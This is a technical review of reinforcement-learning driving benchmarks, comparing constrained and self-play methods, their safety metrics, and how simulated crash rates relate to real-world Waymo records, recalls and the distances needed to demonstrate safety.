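The forecast improved both success and cost in four of the ten comparisons, three of them on Waymo scenes. P3O was the only method that improved on both measures in both datasets. The forecast made both measures worse for CRPO on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya mark some of the changes for the worse as statistically significant, such as the doubled cost of TRPO on nuPlan.

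The cost limit is not stated, so we can't tell from these figures which agents kept within it. A high success rate can also include scenes in which the agent drove unsafely. The ordinary agent with constrained policy optimisation reached its destination in 88 per cent of Waymo scenes and left the road in 16 per cent, so it did both in at least 4 per cent.

### What the effect sizes mean

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report very large effect sizes, which they define as |z|/√n, where z is the test statistic and n is the sample size. For the Lagrangian version of PPO on Waymo scenes, the effect size for success is 0.85; anything above 0.5 counts as large.

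When each scene is either a success or a failure for each agent, the statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of scenes that only the agent with the forecast completed, and c is the number that only the ordinary agent completed. Success rose from 81 to 90 per cent of 1,000 scenes, so b − c is about 90. Even if c were zero, z would be √90, or about 9.5, and the effect size would be 9.5/√1,000 = 0.30.

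The published value of 0.85 makes sense only if n excludes scenes in which both agents succeeded or both failed. In that case, the agent with the forecast did better in at least nine in ten of the remaining scenes. Only about 100 scenes remained, so the rise of nine percentage points in success rate describes the benefit better.

The significance tests also treat the 1,000 scenes as the sample, although each method had only four training runs.

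### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested each agent on the dataset it hadn't trained on.

| Method | Waymo to nuPlan: success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost | nuPlan to Waymo: success | nuPlan to Waymo: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 79% → 83% | 2.13 → 0.86 | 76% → 72% | 2.12 → 2.63 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 65% → 49% | 2.85 → 1.61 | 75% → 60% | 3.49 → 1.45 |
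| TRPO, controller-style multiplier | 56% → 65% | 9.70 → 3.25 | 42% → 69% | 2.95 → 5.43 |
| CRPO | 75% → 77% | 2.50 → 4.56 | 90% → 71% | 7.61 → 3.81 |
| P3O | 75% → 56% | 3.23 → 1.79 | 74% → 92% | 2.22 → 2.68 |

Here the forecast improved both measures in only two of ten comparisons. In seven others, it improved one measure but worsened the other. These results weakly support the claim that forecasts help agents handle new places.

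The evidence on training data is clearer. Averaged over all ten agents, the success rate on Waymo scenes was 85 per cent after training on Waymo and 72 per cent after training on nuPlan. On nuPlan scenes, it was 75 per cent after training on nuPlan and 68 per cent after training on Waymo. Training on the other dataset therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points on Waymo scenes but only 7 on nuPlan scenes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the difference to the greater variety of the Waymo data, whose scenes averaged 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan.

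### Self-play

Recorded scenes are limited in number, and their traffic either ignores the agent or follows a formula. Self-play avoids both limits by having copies of one policy drive all the cars, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

The best-known example of self-play for driving is Gigaflow, a simulator described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It produced 42 years of simulated driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A policy trained on 1.6 billion km of this driving, with no human data, averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

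Distelzweig and colleagues write that training took ten days. At 42 years of driving per hour, that is about 10,000 years. Covering 1.6 billion km in that time requires an average speed of 18 km/h, at which 17.5 years of driving covers close to 3 million km.

For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's figure looks far better than both but isn't directly comparable, because the Gigaflow policy can drive among copies of itself, while human drivers share the road with strangers who make mistakes.

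The simulators GPUDrive and PufferDrive applied the same approach to Waymo scenes. Their main measure is speed. On one server-grade processor, Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 agent steps per second for GPUDrive and 745,000 for PufferDrive, where one agent step moves one car forward by one time step. GPUDrive's developers reported about a million agent steps per second under more favourable conditions. According to Wu and colleagues, both simulators train only vehicles and have no traffic lights. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* used one policy to control up to 64 cars per Waymo scene, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a goal completion rate of over 99 per cent for that policy.

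*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extends PufferDrive to simple camera views. The other systems here give the policy exact positions instead of images.

### A price for crashing, but no limit

These systems have no cost limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward for a collision, like the fixed penalties that constrained methods were meant to replace. Distelzweig and colleagues, for example, give a car 1 point for reaching its goal. In their "normal" driving style, a car that collides loses 3 points plus 0.1 for every m/s of speed, or 4 points at 10 m/s. Ignoring the smaller reward terms and the discount, a car that would otherwise never reach its goal gains on average by taking any risk of a crash below 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. In their "aggressive" style, the car loses 1.3 points for the same crash, and the break-even risk is 43 per cent.

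The trained policies crash far less often than this because there is usually a safer way to reach the goal. But the designer can't specify an acceptable crash rate in advance.

Gigaflow introduced a partial remedy, which Distelzweig and colleagues also use. During training, each car gets its own random set of reward weights as part of its observation. One network learns many driving styles this way, and the designer can choose among them afterwards without retraining. The designer could try different weights until the crash rate was acceptable, but the collision weight has little effect on it. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut that weight from 3 to 0.3, the at-fault collision rate in IDM traffic rose only from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent.

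### TerraZero

TerraZero's policy also learns entirely from rewards, but in more varied traffic. Wu and colleagues take real maps from nuPlan and fill them with copies of the policy, IDM cars, parked and crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians.

They tested it on val14, a standard set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. It scored 94.19 overall, and Gigaflow scored 93.8. It scored 99.02 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 98.4 for Gigaflow, a difference of about seven scenes. Val14 is an easy test, though. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions, scores 92.13.

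InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult scenes, separates the methods better. TerraZero scored 70.87 on InterPlan's official 80 scenes, while the best earlier planner scored 63.66. On the larger set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so such collisions were several times as common as on val14.

TerraZero's training included IDM cars, so the traffic in these tests was partly familiar to it. Its results also don't show how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compares policies trained in traffic that included up to ten copies of themselves to a policy trained as the only learning car. Self-play gave no consistent advantage, even though the self-play policies received twice as many training updates.

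### Meeting unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test how a self-play policy performs among drivers unlike itself. They chose the 1,000 most interactive scenes from Waymo's validation data and drew another 1,000 at random. Each scene runs with eight kinds of traffic, including IDM cars, log replay, copies of a self-play policy, and cautious and aggressive drivers. Another is SMART, a network trained to imitate the human drivers in Waymo's recordings. SMART was the most humanlike of the reactive drivers by a standard measure of realism.

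The table gives results for three planners in the interactive scenes. The first figure is the share of scenes with an at-fault collision and the second is the share in which the ego vehicle reached its goal. The self-play policy earned rewards only for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed and falls back on the self-play policy when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable path.

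| Other cars | Self-play policy | SMART | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5%, 97% | 3.5%, 41% | 0.3%, 95% |
| IDM | 4.0%, 80% | 14.3%, 34% | 0.8%, 77% |
| SMART | 4.6%, 82% | 4.3%, 45% | 2.3%, 84% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.1%, 70% | 35.7%, 12% | 3.6%, 60% |
| Log replay | 21.2%, 64% | 8.7%, 46% | 11.5%, 70% |

The self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its own copies. Over 100 billion agent steps of training, its collision rate among copies stayed close to zero, while its rate among IDM cars remained about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to its training partners.

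Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because SMART and the hybrid also had their lowest collision rates among copies of the self-play policy. Those copies seem to be good at getting out of the way, whichever policy controls the ego vehicle. But SMART's collision rate rose only fourfold from the copies to IDM traffic, compared with eightfold for the self-play policy, so the self-play policy's familiarity with its own copies probably matters too.

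The finding also doesn't apply to every self-play policy. Gigaflow trained on varied driving styles and did well in val14's unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that this approach works but object to the enormous resources needed for training.

### Repairing a policy that waits too long

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a self-play policy that had already trained on varied driving styles for 100 billion steps. The policy's main weakness in BehaviorBench's interactive scenes was hesitation. It ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of tests, caused a collision in 3.8 per cent, and was in a collision without being at fault in 4.5 per cent.

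CounterPlay looks for a better way to handle each failed drive:

1. It returns to an earlier moment, up to six seconds before the failure, when the policy still expected a fairly good result.
2. It repeats the drive from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive.
3. It keeps a repeat only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it otherwise wouldn't have, or sooner than it otherwise would have.
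4. It runs the best repeat again with new random choices, to rule out luck.
5. It trains the policy to drive that way in its normal style.

The third step is the closest thing to a hard constraint in these self-play systems, because no amount of progress can make up for a crash that the ego vehicle causes with another road user.

Wei and colleagues ran CounterPlay for one billion extra steps and compared the result with that of the same number of steps of ordinary self-play. The benchmark score in the table is zero for a failed drive and otherwise depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

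| Policy | Normal style: score | Normal style: at-fault collisions | Aggressive style: score | Aggressive style: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 58.5 | 3.75% | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% | 69.5 | 3.12% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

CounterPlay completed 46 per cent of the drives in which the original policy had run out of time, compared with 5 per cent for more ordinary self-play. In the normal style, though, ordinary self-play reduced collisions slightly more, so CounterPlay's higher score there comes from progress, not safety. Switching the original policy to its aggressive style raised the score even further but also caused more collisions. CounterPlay in the aggressive style had the highest score and the lowest collision rate in the table.

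Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished policy causes more crashes among the other vehicles. The check in the third step applies only to the drives the policy learns from.

### What a crash rate measures

On BehaviorBench, whether the self-play policy or SMART was safer depended on the traffic. In IDM traffic, the self-play policy had at-fault collisions in 4.0 per cent of scenes, compared with 14.3 per cent for SMART. In log replay, the self-play policy's rate rose to 21.2 per cent, while SMART's fell to 8.7 per cent.

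In log replay, other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and the crash rate measures how often the ego vehicle gets in their way. An agent that drives like the recorded human rarely crashes, because the other drivers made room for that human. An agent that arrives earlier or later may crash even if it drives well. This favours SMART, which was trained to imitate people. The self-play policy also relies on other cars yielding, which replayed cars never do. A high crash rate in log replay can therefore result from reckless driving, unusual timing or both, and a fault rule only partly separates them.

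In rule-based traffic, the crash rate leaves out many of the ego vehicle's mistakes because the cars behind it brake instantly. The crashes that still happen are mostly those where the ego vehicle drives into something or where the other cars' rules don't cover the situation.

In self-play, the crash rate measures how well copies of one policy coordinate with each other. Two copies can settle a conflict at a junction through a shared habit that no human follows. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce such habits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a project aimed at streets in Tartu, found that its policies relied too much on other cars' cooperation.

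A crash rate per scene can't be converted into a rate per kilometre without knowing how often scenes like the test ones occur on the road. In a thousand randomly chosen Waymo scenes of 9.1 seconds, copies of the self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues collided with each other three times. The scenes add up to at most 2.5 hours of driving, so that is more than one collision per hour. Gigaflow's rate is one incident in 17.5 years. The policies and maps differ, and so does the kind of test. Each Waymo scene starts the car in moving traffic and gives it a few seconds to reach a goal, so it meets new conflicts far more often than on a continuous drive.

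## How the benchmarks differ from real traffic

Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained in MetaDrive could cause accidents if it drove a real vehicle. Researchers who use simple simulators know about most of the gaps between these and real traffic. They usually defend the simplicity by saying that it makes simulations fast and exactly repeatable, and lets them study one skill at a time.

### Missing road users

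MetaDrive's generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge. Crash estimates from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, suggest how much danger this leaves out. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance as its taxis on similar streets would have had about 1,020 crashes with an injury. Of these, 93 would have involved a pedestrian and 65 a cyclist, together 15 per cent of the total.

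A simulator needs pedestrians to score safety, because they don't stay in lanes and can be badly hurt at speeds that would only dent a car. MetaDrive was designed mainly to test whether agents can handle new roads, which doesn't require pedestrians. Several newer simulators include pedestrians but move them along fixed paths, so they never hesitate or step back when a car comes too close.

### Exact positions instead of sensors

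Many agents in these benchmarks don't have to detect other cars. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes the position and speed of nearby cars directly from the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle's only sensor detects collisions.

Real cars can't see through obstacles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

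Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s², and a child who was standing behind an SUV comes into view 5 metres ahead. The car needs 5.3 metres to stop, so even an instant reaction is slightly too late. An agent that received every road user's position would have had the child's position three seconds earlier, when the car was 24 metres further back.

Li and colleagues gave up realistic images so that MetaDrive could run at 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. Their agents also learned faster from lists of numbers than from camera images.

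Rowe and colleagues go further and argue that learning to drive well doesn't require realistic images at all. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws cars and pedestrians as plain boxes. It can draw scenes about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real streets. Training has three stages:

1. A policy that receives exact positions learns by self-play.
2. A second policy, which sees only the box images, drives in the simulator and learns to plan the paths that the first policy would have taken.
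3. The researchers pair real photographs with box images of the same scenes and retrain only the part of the network that processes images. The planning part stays the same.

In HUGSIM, the self-play network scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained to imitate human drivers. It also hit things at lower speeds, averaging 1.95 m/s compared with 5.27 m/s. Nearly all the cost functions described earlier omit impact speed. In the hardest scenes, however, the self-play network scored only 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the imitating network, because it gave way to aggressive cars and got stuck.

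The results from Rowe and colleagues are good evidence that an agent can learn to plan in a crude simulation that shows objects as boxes, but they don't show that a safety score from that simulation would hold with real cameras. In a simpler version of the system, the HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when they left out one step that made the network process photographs and box images in a similar way. They also acknowledge that boxes can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting.

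### Simplified vehicles and low speeds

Yan and colleagues' agent chooses whether to speed up, slow down, carry on or change lanes, while CARLA's built-in controller steers and brakes. The agent therefore gets no practice with a car that responds late or slides. The usual defence is that this setup isolates the tactical decision, and a real car could divide the work the same way.

The speeds in that study are also low for a highway. The ego vehicle's top speed is 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars start at 5 to 6 m/s. With the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), it would need 75 metres, but the agent can detect other cars only within 50 metres.

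### Denser and stranger traffic

Benchmark traffic is often more demanding than the traffic on an ordinary trip. At the highest of six density levels in the highway study, cars are only 5 to 10 metres apart. In the study's adversarial tests, cars in the next lane may swerve in front of the ego vehicle when it gets close.

Such traffic gives the agent more to learn from, as Schmidt and colleagues' emergency stops did, but the test no longer shows how often dangerous situations would arise on the road.

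Simulated traffic also understates the risk of being hit from behind, because the cars behind the ego vehicle brake instantly. On real roads, front-to-rear collisions are the most common type of injury crash for driverless taxis. Waymo lists 88 of them among about 183 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 169 front-to-rear injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's cars had fewer, but their other injury crashes fell by much more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls by more than the total does. Waymo's front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so they make up a larger share of its injury crashes than they would for human drivers.

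The count includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A simulator whose traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model would miss most of the second kind.

### A policy meant for the streets of Tartu

The most detailed account of what goes wrong between a simulator and a city comes from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an August 2026 paper by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia. They want to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, so they adapted the PufferDrive simulator to that goal:

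- **Map.** They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres across.
- **Traffic.** They added up to 48 stationary vehicles, along with pedestrians who follow fixed paths. In half of the episodes, all traffic lights are off. In the rest, the lights change at random every 0.5 to 10 seconds.
- **Grip.** In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds. The team therefore gave each car a limited, randomly chosen amount of grip.
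- **Response.** Each car steers and accelerates up to 10 per cent more or less than the policy requests. The policy isn't told the difference.

The grip coefficient μ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3. A car can take a bend of radius r at a speed of at most √(μgr), where g is 9.81 m/s². For a radius of 20 metres, that is 42 km/h when μ is 0.7 and 57 km/h when μ is 1.3. On a wet or icy road, μ can be far below 0.7.

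Without the varied response, the policies made no meaningful progress when the team moved them to CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. A policy that fails to transfer between two simulators for this reason would probably struggle in a real car too.

Sisask and colleagues trained two kinds of network. The Transformer, the type used in language models, finished more of its routes than the other. It trained on 57 years of simulated driving and had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's network, so the comparison with Gigaflow isn't equal.

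On CARLA's standard test routes, the Transformer had a driving score of 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. This score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. But the two policies had broadly similar records of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians across three sets of CARLA routes, so a benchmark that counted only those collisions would have rated them about equally safe.

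Much of the difference came from red lights, stop signs and unfinished routes. The team reviewed 110 red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the light changed after the car had already crossed the stop line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The training simulator penalised cars for touching the line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so this detour avoided the penalty.

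They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 per cent, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the team had not penalised crossing either kind, and the policy had no incentive to stop on an empty road.

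The Transformer collided in 2.2 per cent of recorded Waymo scenes with reactive traffic, and Gigaflow in 0.43 per cent. Of the 56 failures that the team inspected, 20 per cent were artefacts in which another vehicle had appeared right in front of the ego vehicle or inside it.

### Rules and courtesy in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues then built their own tests on the Tartu map.

| Situation | Tests | Result |
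|---|---|---|
| Car starts in the wrong lane for its turn | 128 | It changed lane in time in all but one |
| Two cars meet, one on the main road and one behind a yield line | 63 | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crosswalk | 64 | The car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walks across | 64 | The car stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15% |

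The car changed lane in time even though no reward term directly rewarded this, which is encouraging. For left turns, though, it usually changed lane only 1 to 3 seconds before turning, which would alarm a driver behind.

The yield-line result shows that a policy that avoids collisions in testing might still be unsafe around human drivers. When the team hid the yield lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 tests, so it was probably ignoring the lines. It probably avoided collisions because both cars were driven by copies of the same policy and shared a habit. A human driver on the main road would instead expect the other car to wait.

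Some of this is easy to fix. The team suggests penalties for passing a waiting pedestrian and for running a red light at a junction, whichever lane the car is in. Yielding is harder because they haven't found a general method for a program to decide whether a car yielded at a line, so they suggest learning that behaviour from human drivers.

The team concludes that collision and off-road rates are still too high for real streets. Larger networks and longer training may help, as Gigaflow's far better scores suggest. But the policies rely on perfect knowledge of every nearby vehicle, so the team plans to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training.

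### People in the same simulated traffic

In their June 2026 study, Yan and colleagues used a driver-in-the-loop simulator, which lets a person drive in the simulated world. It had a moving platform and a virtual-reality headset, and was linked to CARLA. Ten people drove under the same conditions as the agents.

Most benchmarks don't report how human drivers perform in the same scenes. If people also crash in 5 per cent of a benchmark's episodes, the scenes are very difficult and an agent's 5 per cent crash rate is less alarming. In this study, human safety varied with traffic density. The researchers report only the average of the ten drivers, so the differences between them are unknown. Drivers may also take more risks when a crash can't hurt them.

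The agent combines up to eleven networks with a safety rule. The rule calculates the gap needed to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the rule rejects the first network's action, a second network chooses from the remaining actions, and so on until an action passes.

The table compares this agent with a Lagrangian agent and an ordinary deep Q-network. It gives the share of test episodes without a collision.

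| Scenario | Yan and colleagues | Lagrangian | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 96.9% | 8.6% |
| Merging | 100% | 57.1% | 97.3% |
| Exiting | 100% | 40.0% | 62.1% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 92.9% | 37.9% | 5.0% |
| Merging, adversarial | 95.4% | 48.7% | 62.0% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 92.7% | 64.2% | 27.5% |

Yan and colleagues' agent had no collisions in ordinary merges or when taking the exit, but it completed only 89.8 per cent of the merges and 80.2 per cent of the exits. On a three-lane road, its collision rate rose from 0 to 13.4 per cent when other cars could force their way in. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method avoids collisions both during and after training, but their own adversarial tests contradict this.

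The safety rule accounts for a car ahead braking hard, but not for a car swerving in from the side at close range. The study narrows one gap with real traffic by adding human drivers, but most remain. The other cars are still simulated, and the agent still receives exact positions. The researchers plan to add perception before real-world tests.

### How often people and driverless cars crash

American drivers have about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, according to government figures cited in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That is 2.1 crashes per million miles, or 1.3 per million km.

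The largest published record for a driverless service covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The table converts Waymo's figures to crashes per million km. The figures for human drivers are Waymo's estimates for the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.42 | 2.34 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.18 | 1.00 |
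| Airbag opens in the car being counted | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.007 | 0.13 |

These rates include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human rate for injury crashes is higher than the national rate for all police-reported crashes because the two are defined differently. Waymo's comparison counts vehicles, so a crash between two cars counts twice. It also leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, and adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

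Waymo chose these methods itself and says that no perfect comparison exists. But its own crash rates come from reports it is required to file, and it publishes a list of those reports so that others can repeat the analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles.

Insurance claims show a similar result and don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer.

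This record comes from one company's complete system, including its sensors, maps, remote staff and limits on where the cars may go. It is not evidence that the benchmark agents in the previous sections would be safe on the same streets.

### From crashes per episode to crashes per kilometre

If an agent crashes in 1 per cent of episodes and an average episode covers 300 metres (40 seconds at 7.5 m/s), it crashes once every 30 km, or about 33,000 times per million km. The table repeats the calculation for other episode lengths and compares each result with the American rate of 1.3 police-reported crashes per million km.

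| Average episode | Crashes per million km | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| 300 m | 33,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 km | 10,000 | 7,700 |

The conversion is only illustrative, because difficult manoeuvres are much rarer on a normal trip than in benchmark episodes. If the agent met one every 10 km and never crashed anywhere else, its crash rate would be 1,000 per million km instead of 33,000.

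Simulators and real-world records also count crashes differently. A simulator may count a touched cone, but a police report usually requires noticeable damage. In 41 per cent of the crashes that Waymo has to report, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. But if simulated traffic brakes for the agent's mistakes, the benchmark crash rate will be too low. These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way.

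A collision-free benchmark result does not rule out a high crash rate. The highway agent of Yan and colleagues had no collisions in 1,000 ordinary three-lane episodes, but each lasted at most 40 seconds at an average of 7.34 m/s, for a total of at most 294 km. By the 3/n rule, the agent's true rate in that simulated traffic could be about 10,000 crashes per million km.

*TeraSim* (2025) tries to measure a meaningful crash rate per mile by simulating traffic in which dangerous events are about as common as in real life. Its team tested the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. The planner received exact positions and crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or about 2,600 times per million km. The team puts the average human driver at 1.86 crashes per million miles, so the planner's rate was about 2,000 times as high. The planner's rate is a better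 basis for comparison than the table above, but it still depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

### The distance needed to demonstrate safety

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety on the road. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n rule, with miles in place of test drives. If human drivers have a rate of F deaths per mile, a fleet has to drive about 3/F miles without a death. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years, and a single death would mean driving much further. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

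Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes less driving to establish their rate. The next table applies the same formula to Waymo's injury rates for human drivers and converts the resulting distances into 300-metre benchmark episodes.

| Outcome | Distance needed without one | Episodes of 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 443 million km | 1.5 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 23 million km | 77 million |
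| Any reported injury | 1.3 million km | 4.3 million |

The largest test of a constrained agent described so far used 2,000 drives per policy. A fast simulator could run millions, but those drives would establish the crash rate only in the simulator's own traffic.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. That mileage alone doesn't establish the death rate, because the rates above combine deaths with serious injuries. The formula also assumes that the same system drives every mile, but companies keep changing their software.

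### A school-bus fault from a software update

One such change caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. American drivers have to stop while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. The cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a courtesy rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025.

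In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this mistake too.

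In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Would a benchmark have shown these failures?

Regulators have found other problems that cause few or no crashes. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. The head of NHTSA called this a "clear pattern" (*Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, Claims Journal, 2026).

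Two Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned unusual road conditions. According to NHTSA, cars in one recall could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, while cars in the other could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on repairs.

The table compares these failures with the closest situations in the benchmarks described so far.

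| Failure on the road | Closest benchmark situation | Would the failure add to the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | Stop lines in the Tartu tests | No, unless the car hit someone |
| Hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked car | Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator, jaywalkers in TerraZero | Yes, but exact positions can remove the surprise |
| Entering a closed construction zone | Cones and barriers in MetaDrive, construction zones in TerraZero | Only if the car hit something or left the road |
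| Driving into standing water | Random grip in the Tartu simulator | Only if the car then crashed or left the road |
| Blocking an ambulance | None | No, because a stationary car usually costs nothing |

A cost function based on crashes would have missed the school-bus fault, since Waymo knew of no collisions. A cost for passing the bus would be simple to add, but someone would first have to think of it. The fault also arose from a conflict between two sensible rules, and only after a change to a different part of the software. A benchmark that tests one skill at a time is poorly suited to finding such conflicts.

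These benchmarks are designed to compare training methods, not to approve cars for the road. Li and colleagues leave a systematic way of describing rare, dangerous scenes to future work. Once a scene is described, such as children near a stopped school bus, a simulator can repeat it for every new software release, with small changes to the bus, the children and the traffic. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault more slowly, in October 2025, after the company's cars had begun passing stopped buses more often on real streets.
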